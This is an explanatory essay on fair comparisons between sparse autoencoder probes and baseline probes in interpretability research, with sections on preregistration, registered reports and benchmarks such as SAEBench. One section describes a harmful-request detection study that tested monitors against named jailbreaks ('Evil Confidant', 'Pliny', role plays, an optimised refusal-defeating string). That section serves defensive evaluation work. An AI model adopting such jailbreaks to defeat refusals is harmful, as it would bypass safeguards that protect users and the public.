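The design needs validation data that resemble the test data. This requirement isn't met when the training labels are wrong or the test data come from a different distribution, so for those two conditions the team compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

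| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Quiver | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One against one | Worse on average |
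| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test data, such as translations | One against one | Often worse |

The practitioner would sometimes have chosen an SAE probe under the harder conditions too, on up to 40 datasets, but these choices didn't improve the average. The team didn't repeat the distribution shift condition on Llama 3.1 8B, but the results were similar for every condition it did repeat.

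Kantamneni and colleagues note that adding several SAE probes to the quiver at once gives the selection step several chances to pick one that looked good by luck. This can push the result below zero even if SAE probes are no worse than the baselines. But the best SAE probes also trailed the best baselines when the team compared their test scores directly, so the quiver design didn't cause the negative result.

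### How a better baseline removed the gain from pooling

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on their bioweapons prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result and wanted to know why. It may have come from a single dataset that happened to suit SAEs, but they couldn't check this because they didn't have the dataset.

The other possibility was that the baseline was weak. The Anthropic researchers had max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations across tokens. A latent's maximum indicates whether its concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. A single dimension of the raw activations usually has no such meaning, so taking the maximum of each one combines unrelated values from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooled raw activations made a poor baseline.

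They built a better one, an attention probe with the score

Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = softmaxₜ(xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the vector of activations at token t. The learned vector q determines each token's weight aₜ (softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1), and the probe uses the learned vector v to classify. A probe like this can find the relevant part of a long prompt without an SAE.

The SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once the baselines could use this probe and both sides could choose between pooling and the last token. A paper that had let only the SAE probes pool would have reported a win rate of 19.6%, about nine times the original 2.2%.

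The percentages are less precise than they look. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 random datasets, but their results table lists 46. The three rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no whole number of wins out of 60 gives any of them. The right number is therefore probably 46, which would make the 2.2% a single dataset. On 14 of the 46, logistic regression on the last token already had an AUC of at least 0.999, so another method could hardly do better. The rates show how much a conclusion can depend on the baseline, but they are only a rough guide to how often SAE probes would win on a new problem.

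### Finding faults in data

SAEs looked more useful for inspecting datasets. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels, and often the labels were wrong. For example, "He will can go" was labelled grammatical. When the team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them.

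Ordinary logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, although the researchers had first thought that only SAEs could make discoveries like this. In another dataset, an SAE latent led the team to notice that AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. At Nanda's suggestion, they ran a logistic regression classifier over millions of words of unrelated text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

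One apparent advantage remained on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, where the single latent did better than a 128-latent SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that has learned the faulty labels less closely will do better on the sentences with those labels. All three had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the other sentences.

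The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines and found these reversals discouraging. They still think SAEs were easier to use for this kind of inspection, partly because websites already offer searchable descriptions of latents. They also expect their logistic regression trick would fail if the fault in the data were only the second or third most useful cue, since a classifier gives only one direction to inspect.

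### Detecting harmful requests under new disguises

Smith and colleagues put more work into one task, detecting harmful requests. They wanted a task that was measurable, mattered to other people, and seemed to offer SAEs an advantage, and this one fit. They labelled each request by what the user was asking for, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

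The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. The team added one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. Three of the jailbreaks were role plays, including one with a "cocky genius" character, and the fourth was a string of text optimised to defeat refusals. The team also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

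For the out-of-distribution test, the team used other collections of requests and two jailbreaks that were new to the probes, "Evil Confidant" and "Pliny". The misleading harmless requests were also new, and asked the model to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test, all run through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

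A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. With five or more latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on the training and validation data but did worse than the linear probe on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite, since the argument for using a few latents was that they would generalize better.

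Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which shows whether the SAE had lost relevant information. Compared with probes on the raw activations, AUC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data, at about 0.95. At that AUC, the probe would rank a harmless request above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the probe on raw activations. Gaps that look small in AUC can therefore matter a good deal to someone running a monitor.

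A baseline this good also limits what the task could show, because an SAE probe could tie with the linear probe but had almost no room to beat it. The team had allowed for this by deciding that coming close would count in favour of SAEs if the method worked in a substantially different way. The scores alone could still show a failure, but a success would have needed a further argument that the method was different enough.

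### Extra work for one side

After the disappointing first results, the team suspected that the problem was its SAEs, which had been trained on general text formatted to look like user prompts rather than on the model's own conversations.

Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also continued training the old ones. They reset some latents at random in case all the existing ones were already in use, and added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data. Any training on real conversations helped, but the variations made no clear difference. The improvement closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

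The team did not put similar work into improving the linear probe. That was fair because the SAEs lost, and the extra work on them makes it harder to blame their loss on a lack of effort. If the retrained SAEs had won, the unequal effort would have been a reason for suspicion, and the team would have had to work about as hard on the probe before claiming a win.

A researcher can reasonably keep improving whichever method is behind, as long as she doesn't stop once her favourite takes the lead. When pooling put SAE probes ahead on some datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues went on to improve the baselines. Under this rule, our researcher would have to try an attention probe on threats before publishing.

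The rule sets no stopping point, and defenders of SAEs can always propose another improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues mention work by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety datasets. The SAE probes used all the tokens and all the latents, with each latent converted to on or off, while the baselines used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting latents to on or off in their own pooled comparison, and it made SAE probes worse. They accept that more tuning might still let SAE probes win, but want researchers to put "equivalent effort" into the baselines.

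Equivalent effort is hard to define. That study tried ten settings per classifier, but the baselines had five types of classifier and the SAE probes had one, while the SAE probes benefited from an SAE that somebody else had already trained using a lot of compute. The team also chose the layer that suited the baselines, but it chose which SAEs to use by looking at test scores averaged over all the datasets, which leaked test information slightly and, if anything, helped the SAEs. A paper can't make two such different methods equal, but it can list what each one got so that readers can judge whether the better-scoring method needed those advantages to win.

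### Whether a perfect autoencoder would have lost too

We may learn little about SAEs from their losing a fair comparison if no SAE could have won it. One reader of the team's post imagined an ideal SAE that reconstructed activations without error and whose latents each matched a feature the model uses. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers, but the reader doubted, for several reasons, that it would win these probing comparisons.

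The simplest possible explanation for the SAE probes' weaker results is the choice of layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for every task, and a model may represent a concept cleanly at a different layer. A probe on raw activations can still work at a poorly chosen layer by combining hundreds of weak signals, but an SAE probe with 16 latents can't. Some concepts may also have no clean representation at any layer. For example, a model reading two sentences may never compute whether one follows from the other unless prompted to. Other concepts might be represented cleanly, but by more small features than the probe can use.

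One reply to the objection about layers, in the same discussion, granted that using a single layer somewhat favours the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference. An easy way to address the objection is to put every method into the quiver at several layers and use the validation data to choose among them.

The broader objection was partly conceded. The probing results don't matter much to someone who wants SAEs only to discover unexpected features. They fit the idea that SAEs capture the model's own concepts and that these differ from the concepts people care about. But if so, SAEs are less useful in practice than many researchers had hoped, even if the SAEs themselves are not at fault.

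A reader of the DeepMind study made the same point with an invented word. The model might have no concept of harmful intent but have one of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always coincides with it. A good SAE would find the schmarmful latent but perform worse than a linear probe, because the researchers trained the probe on the same human definition they used for testing. The reader suggested predicting something the model itself will do, such as refusing a request after reading part of it. That would remove the mismatch between human and model concepts, but a linear probe could also be trained on this task and might still outperform the SAE.

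Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt, and write that they are now much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or it may, but their SAEs may have missed some of them. Better SAEs would help only in the second case, and the experiment doesn't show which is true. Accidental patterns in the training data might also have their own latents, and a probe on a few latents could use those just as easily as the right ones.

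### Evidence against SAEs and evidence against interpretability

Marks thinks researchers made the mistake earlier, when they chose the tasks. He is glad they test interpretability on practical problems but disappointed by their "bad judgement" about which problems it could realistically help with. He had seen no strong reason to expect probes on a few latents to generalise better, even with perfect SAEs.

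If he is right, the result is evidence less against SAEs than against interpretability as a whole, because a better technique for finding concepts would also have failed. He treats poor reconstruction and latents with unclear meanings as evidence against SAEs alone.

Marks sorts the successes of rival methods in the same way. In an auditing game, where researchers look for a hidden property that colleagues have planted in a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs. That search involves no interpretability, so he counts the result almost entirely against the field. When linear probes also found faults in datasets, he thought the credit arguably passed from SAEs to another interpretability method.

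Marks counts a linear probe as interpretability only if somebody examines the direction it has learned. A probe that just sorts requests into harmful and harmless is ordinary machine learning, so when it beats an SAE on that task, he thinks people should lower their estimate of how much interpretability has to offer for that task.

Nanda would have been content with an SAE probe that came a close second, but he took the wide gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

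Marks does consider one kind of probing experiment a fair test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three of their altered datasets, with OpenAI's o1 language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and the team kept only the top few. On two of the datasets, keeping a single latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052.

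That gain was small compared with the damage from changing the data. The living-room latent that missed the French phrase had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation. Its description was accurate but incomplete, so even sensible selection could not have revealed the problem. In this example at least, the fault lay in what the SAE had learned, which supports Nanda's argument more than Marks's.

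### Badly learned dictionaries

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis by constructing the ideal case. It assumes that activations are a weighted sum of concepts, y = Wz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of W, called the dictionary, is one concept's direction. A model may have far more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so many different z could produce the same y. The right z can be recovered only because few concepts are present at once.

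When a model represents many more concepts than it has activation values, identifying which concepts are present generally takes a nonlinear method. One estimate is that, with a million concepts of which 100 are present, nonlinear methods need about 920 activation values and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. A linear probe can therefore do well on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on new ones.

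Although an SAE is nonlinear, it can fail because it learned the wrong dictionary or because its encoder, which estimates z in a single pass, handles new combinations of concepts badly. To test these explanations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an algorithm that solves for z separately on each input. The gap remained. When they gave the same algorithm the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. They conclude that SAEs fail because they learn dictionary directions that are substantially wrong.

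This weakens the claim that even an ideal SAE would lose, since something like an ideal SAE succeeded. But it succeeded on artificial data that obeyed the equation exactly, where the concepts to recover were the ones the researchers had put in. Such data can't settle the objection that human concepts may not match the model's. The linear probe in the DeepMind study also lost almost no accuracy on new jailbreaks, so linear methods don't always fail as predicted.

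On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that solving for each input with a learned dictionary beat probes on raw activations for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For Gemma 2 2B, they report that it beat one standard type of SAE on all eight datasets. This is a weaker claim, because probes on raw activations had already beaten SAEs. They also have no dictionary-learning method that works for large models. An older method found better dictionaries than SAEs when there were few concepts, but both failed when there were many.

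Kantamneni and colleagues proposed testing probes on small networks trained on board game moves, a setting between artificial data and a full language model. Researchers know many of the features these networks should represent, such as which piece stands on which square. A probe built on those known features would show whether correct concepts help at all when data are scarce or unfamiliar. If they don't, better SAEs won't fix the reason SAE probes did worse than the baselines.

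## Writing down the tasks before the experiment

A researcher who has chosen strong baselines can still wait for the scores before deciding which tasks to report and when to stop improving either method. With preregistration, she makes these decisions before seeing any results, by writing down her hypothesis, tasks and analysis and depositing the document in a registry that dates it and keeps the original. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan.

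Writing down a plan doesn't stop journals from preferring positive results, so some journals offer registered reports. As *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes, authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions the evidence supports. The authors then run the study and submit the full paper. The reviewers may not revisit the methods at this stage, but they still check the work. Under one set of *Registered Reports Guidelines*, they assess whether the data passed the quality checks agreed beforehand and whether any unplanned analyses are sound and informative.

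The first journal to work this way was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, from 1976 to 1992. Mainstream psychology journals adopted the format in 2013. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 295 journals offered it, mostly in the life and social sciences.

### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute (*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, 2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

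The registered trials are exactly the later ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. Many of the trials were also registered after they had started. According to the paper's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, the year the registry opened.

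Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success. Our researcher would be doing the same thing if she tried twenty kinds of harmful request and then wrote a paper only about threats.

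*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella warn that removing bias may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who know the journal will publish their results anyway may test riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract researchers who were already careful.

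Preregistration without the promise of publication has weaker support. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found almost identical rates of positive results, at 69% and 68%, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. None of these comparisons was randomised. *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (Nosek, 2022) proposed a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of the format from the habits of the people who choose it.

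### What the plan has to fix

A researcher can change most of the choices in an interpretability experiment in an afternoon, so her plan has to cover more than the main outcome:

- The claim. She has to say whether it covers threats alone or harmful requests in general, because the two need different tasks.
- The population of tasks and the rule for drawing from it. If she names her tasks one by one, she may still name the ones that suit latents. A random draw gives a result that applies to the whole population she described.
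- Exclusions. She needs a rule for dropping tasks that she can apply without seeing the scores, so that a disappointing result can't be the reason.
- Models and layers. The choice of layer can determine which method wins.
- Baselines and the tuning budget. Without a budget, she will be tempted to stop work on the baseline as soon as the SAE probe is ahead.
- The metric and the way of combining tasks. Suppose latents gain 6 points on five tasks and lose 1 point on the other fifteen. They are ahead by 0.75 points on average, but they lose three-quarters of the comparisons.
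- Thresholds for success and for failure. Researchers often set only the first, and then any result short of success can pass as promising.
- Deviations. Something always goes wrong, and readers need to know whether she changed the plan before or after she saw the scores.

### A plan for the probe comparison

Our researcher has already tried twenty kinds of harmful request. They can serve as development tasks, on which she may try anything she likes, but she needs others to confirm the result. A complete plan could be this short:

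1. Claim: for harmful requests sent to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, logistic regression on SAE latents has a higher AUC than logistic regression on raw activations, averaged over kinds of request.
2. Development tasks: the twenty kinds already tried, including threats. All design choices come from these tasks, and their scores don't count towards the verdict.
3. Confirmation tasks: the attached list names 100 other kinds of harmful request, compiled from AI companies' published usage rules. The first national lottery draw after registration seeds a program that shuffles the list. The first 40 usable kinds are the confirmation tasks, and collection of examples starts only then.
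4. Exclusions: two people label every example without seeing any probe's scores. A kind of request is unusable if they disagree on more than 10% of its examples or if they find fewer than 500 harmful ones. The paper names every kind dropped.
5. Model and layers: all methods may use any of three named layers, and the SAEs are the ready-made Gemma Scope ones.
6. Methods and tuning: the SAE probe uses 16 or 128 latents. The SAE probe, logistic regression and an attention probe get 24 listed settings each, and validation AUC decides which setting to use on each task. No retraining of the SAEs.
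7. Metric: AUC on held-out requests with jailbreaks that were absent from training. The result for a task is the SAE probe's AUC minus that of logistic regression, in percentage points, and D is the plain average over the 40 tasks.
8. Verdicts: "better" if D is at least 1.5 and its 95% interval lies above 0. "No useful advantage" if the whole interval lies below 1.5. "Unresolved" otherwise. If logistic regression averages above 0.98, the verdict is "tasks too easy" whatever D is. The paper recommends SAE probes for practical use only if they also pass the test for "better" against the attention probe.
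9. Deviations: the paper lists each change, its date, and whether the researcher had seen any confirmation scores. It also reports the result under the original plan wherever possible, and labels every other analysis as unregistered.

She should check before registering that forty tasks are enough. Under the earlier assumption that measured differences vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2.83 points, the standard error of D is

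2.83 / √40 ≈ 0.45 points

and the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either side. If latents are no better on average, she has roughly a 90% chance of reaching "no useful advantage" and well under a 1% chance of a false "better". If their true average advantage is 2 points, she has about an 87% chance of reaching "better".

In the earlier example, the SAE probe was better on threats but no better on average, so this plan would most likely end in "no useful advantage". She could still register a narrower claim about threats and test it on new threats with retrained probes.

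Writing the plan takes a few hours. Preparing forty labelled datasets takes far longer, but a claim about harmful requests in general needs something like them whether or not the researcher registers it. With a registered report, she would also have to wait for a first round of review before running the experiment, which a plan deposited in a registry doesn't require.

### A registered study of how researchers score explanations

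*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) is a real interpretability study that can be compared with this plan. It concerns the readability scores that researchers give to latents. In a version of this scoring called fuzzing, a language model sees short snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the latent's description.

Chen found that the position of the marked token in a snippet can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a website that stores such tests, cuts most of its snippets for GPT-2 small to 17 tokens, with the latent's strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

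The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from code whose exact version was uncertain. When the marks on the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. A second rule only counts the marks, so its score of 0.969 doesn't depend on where they fall on the negative examples.

A shortcut like this does the most damage if it changes which latents appear to have good descriptions. Before testing for that on 49 latents, with a commercial model called Jev as the scorer, Chen wrote the decision rule. The verdict would be "harm" if scores on the stored snippets correlated more strongly with the position shortcut than with scores on clean text, with an interval that excluded zero. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the shortcut and 0.73 with the clean scores, so Chen had to report the verdict "geometry confound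 present, ranking harm not shown".

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on clean text, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 latents. This result is more dramatic than the registered one, but Chen reports that it was added after the registered test and points out that the two sets of text also differ in length and composition, so the shortcut may not have caused the drop.

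Chen registered several other tests, with mixed results:

| Registered question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Do the cued and clean texts favour different descriptions of the same latent? | Not shown, and the scorer couldn't have told with so few snippets |
| Does a small model trained on the cued snippets rely on shortcuts? | Not shown |
| Does Jev score higher than GPT-4's published simulations on 400 neurons? | Yes, 0.197 against 0.160 |
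| Does Jev also lead when the measure is rank correlation? | No clear difference in one version, GPT-4 ahead in another |
| Does an open 8-billion-parameter model use the descriptions on clean text? | Yes |

The trained model's result illustrates the complaint that registration is too rigid. One of Chen's conditions for a shortcut was that the model should keep at least half its score when given a blank description. It kept 12%, so the registered answer was "not shown". But this was a poor test, because the model had never seen a blank description in training. An identical model trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the full model's score, which suggests that much of the score doesn't require reading the description. Chen reports both results. A bad criterion can produce an unhelpful verdict, but the researcher can still explain why the criterion was bad, add a better analysis and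 label it separately.

The registration also allowed for practical changes. A trial run of the open model failed on 21 of 100 sequences because of a technical setting, so Chen changed the setting before the full run and disclosed the change. Chen also lists the unregistered analyses. One of them, which Chen labels "post hoc" in the abstract, found that a rule beat GPT-4's published scores on OpenAI's data just by predicting activity on the first five sequences in each file.

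The study has two weaknesses that our researcher could avoid. Chen later ran the harm test on simulated rankings and found that it detected harm every time only when the shortcut made up at least 70% of the mixture. The test could easily have missed a milder distortion, so "not shown" is weak reassurance. A simulation before registration would have revealed this. Chen also plans to release the registration files only when the paper is published. Until then, readers can't check that the rules came before the results.

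### When the results may already exist

Even a public time stamp proves only that a plan existed on a certain day, and the results may already have existed by then. Investigators in a heart trial can't know the results in advance because they have to wait to see which patients have heart attacks. But our researcher works on a model that anyone can download, and she can train a linear probe in minutes, so she could run every comparison the day before she registers her plan.

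Machine-learning researchers have tried to adopt preregistration. A workshop at NeurIPS 2020, one of the field's largest conferences, reviewed proposals before the researchers had results, and Hofman and colleagues (2023) wrote a short registration template for predictive modelling. But neither method shows whether someone has already run the experiment.

For finished studies, some journals offer results-blind review, in which the authors know the results but the reviewers don't. Chambers and Tzavella note that this can't stop authors from selecting what they submit, and that it comes too late for reviewers to improve the design.

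Nobody can fully enforce a plan, but a plan can still make cheating harder and less useful. If our researcher has to state which experiments she has already run, she would have to lie to leave one out, and most researchers who drift into selective reporting would not write a false statement. The lottery draw helps even if she does lie, because she can't know which 40 of the 100 kinds will count. If she had secretly run all 100 and found latents ahead on average, her claim would probably be true of that list. She could then cheat only by rewriting the list until latents came out ahead, and she would have to do that without the examples that will decide the result, because she collects those only after the draw.

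### Waiting for the next model

Researchers who use language models to label data can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. To mitigate this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. She then waits for the first eligible release and runs the registered analysis on that model.

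Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where any finding would be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No intervention took place between the days, so the second should have come out lower about half the time. They ran 11 configurations, which differed in wording, randomness settings and other details, across 20 models from four companies.

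| Task | True rate | What counted as a false finding | False findings | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this review written by AI? | 0% | At least 3% labelled AI | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Did the second day have fewer calories? | 50% | At least 53% for the second day | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations across the two tasks had produced a false finding on the last model before registration, but only one did so again on Grok 4.20.

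The base rate of false findings in the diary task was 24% (44 of the 184 combinations of model and configuration that gave usable answers). A combination picked at random would therefore have been harmless 76% of the time, slightly more often than configurations that had just produced a false finding (73%). In the registered run, two of the five configurations that had seemed harmless on the previous model produced a false finding in the diary task on Grok 4.20, compared with one of the six that had not seemed harmless.

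That is partly good news for the protocol, because searching for a favourable prompt on today's model gains a researcher almost nothing on the next one. It also suggests that many of the diary findings were noise. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time. Testing the same model on new diaries might have exposed many of the false findings without waiting for the next model. Thomas and colleagues compared testing on the next model with repeating the test on the old one, but only for real effects that they had built into the diary data. The two methods detected those effects about equally often.

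Thomas and colleagues answer two objections to the protocol. The first is that waiting for a newer model would protect a researcher just as well. But four of the six models released after their registration still produced a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited without committing to a plan could still search for a configuration that produced one. The second is that someone could secretly register many configurations and publish only the one that gave the result they wanted. This is a real danger, because in the diary task 15 of the 18 models with usable answers gave a false finding under at least one of the eleven configurations. Thomas and colleagues reply that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF, another registry, makes every plan public after an embargo. Those measures would work better if all researchers had to use a single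 registry.

The wait is short, at least for this kind of work. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model.

### From prompts to activations

The protocol is harder to follow when the experiment needs a model's internals. Thomas and colleagues could send prompts to any company's model through a paid service. Our researcher needs activations, which such services don't normally provide. Unless she works at the company, her eligible models would be limited to those she can download, and the ten-day median doesn't apply to them.

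A prompt also works unchanged on a new model, but a probe has to be rebuilt. The weights w of a logistic regression fit one model's activations, and the next model may have a different number of layers and longer or shorter lists of activations. She would therefore have to register a recipe for building the probe, including how to choose the layer. That is easy for logistic regression. But a new model may be released without SAEs, and training them involves many settings. Any setting she leaves open gives her another chance to search for a favourable result. She could register the training code and a compute budget, or she could limit eligible models to those for which another group has released SAEs and set a date on which the plan lapses if none appears.

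A loss on the new model would also be harder to interpret. The number of calories in a food diary is the same whichever model reads it, so a real effect should show up on any competent model. But whether there is a clean latent for threats depends on the model and the SAE trained on it. If latents won on Gemma 2 9B and lost on its successor, the original result might have been a fluke, the new SAE might be poor, or latents might really have been better only on the old model. Registering for the next model therefore suits general claims about a technique, such as "SAE probes beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests", much better than claims about a mechanism in one particular model.

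A claim about one model has to be tested on new data. Our researcher could use jailbreaks that people invent after she registers, or examples that somebody else has kept from her. Her plan relies instead on collecting requests after the lottery draw. But she also wrote the list of 100 kinds of request, and she could have written one that suits latents even without running any probes.

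## Tasks set by other people

If someone else writes the list of requests, our researcher can't fill it with ones that suit latents. But that person may also favour a technique, and our researcher still decides how much effort to put into each method and whether to publish if latents do worse.

Interpretability researchers have begun to share tasks, both as public benchmarks and as models in which one team hides something for others to find. Some have also tried using AI agents to rerun finished experiments. By then the task has already been chosen, but a rerun can show whether the reported result replicates.

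### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out to give SAE researchers something better to aim at than reconstruction. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight metrics. One is a version of reconstruction called loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal error at predicting the next token, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Another metric is the readability of latents. The other six test how the SAE handles concepts that people have chosen:

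- Sparse probing trains a probe on the one latent, or the few, that best match a concept.
- Absorption looks for holes in a latent. A latent for words starting with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them because other latents have taken those over.
- RAVEL is the fact-editing test that moves Paris to Japan.
- Unlearning suppresses latents associated with biology, then checks that the model gets worse at biology questions and not at others.
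- Spurious correlation removal measures how well a version of SHIFT works when it switches off a fixed number of latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession, and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work.

The results are a good reason not to rely on reconstruction alone. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and finer concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than two other designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they ranked first on five of the eight metrics. For most other designs, a larger dictionary improved reconstruction and readability but made the SAE worse at separating concepts.

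It is less clear whether newer designs are more useful. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at removing spurious correlations disappeared on the smaller language model, and they often lost their lead when more than 200 latents were active. The original SAE design did about as well as its successors on unlearning, which is perhaps the closest of the eight to a job that someone outside interpretability would want done.

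Karvonen, Rager, Nanda and Marks designed the suite and selected the tests. All four had worked on SAEs, and Nanda had co-written the proposal for Matryoshka SAEs, the design that performed best. Matryoshka's result doesn't show bias, since the other three had helped develop p-annealing, which at high sparsity reconstructed activations worse than every design except the original. But people who use a technique tend to test for what they already hope it can do. For example, two of the eight tests were based on SHIFT, which Marks and Rager had helped invent.

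The larger limitation is that SAEBench ranks SAEs against other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept for variety. An SAE design can therefore rank first without being the best tool for any of these tasks. The paper does report that SAEs beat probes on single values from the raw activations. Those probes had an accuracy of 0.65, and they are a weak baseline because an ordinary linear probe uses all the values at once.

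Even so, a fixed list of tests makes selective reporting easier to spot. If a paper on a new SAE gives scores for only three of the eight metrics, readers can see that five are missing. Without such a list, they wouldn't know to ask our researcher about her nineteen missing kinds of request.

### Benchmarks that admit rival methods

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests steering in general, so it can include methods that don't use SAEs. A language model grades the steered answers on the same three points as in Wang and colleagues' steering experiment. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE steering did worse than prompting the model. It also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. AxBench took its concepts from published descriptions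 of SAE latents, so if anything the choice of tasks should have helped SAEs.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, scores methods for finding circuits and for locating a particular variable inside a model. SAE latents were no better than the model's neurons at locating variables.

These results would be hard to get from a benchmark restricted to SAEs, even if its tasks were chosen fairly. When other people design a benchmark, they choose the methods it compares as well as the tasks.

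### Testing the benchmark

A benchmark can be impartial and still measure the wrong thing. In 2026, Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, tested six of its metrics, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

He began by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to be noise, because the SAE hadn't changed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about

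t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

before a researcher can be reasonably confident that one is better. (Here t is 2.78, the usual value for 95% confidence when five runs provide the estimate of s.)

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, original five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Readability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
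| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last of these, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average for a single run to show that it is better.

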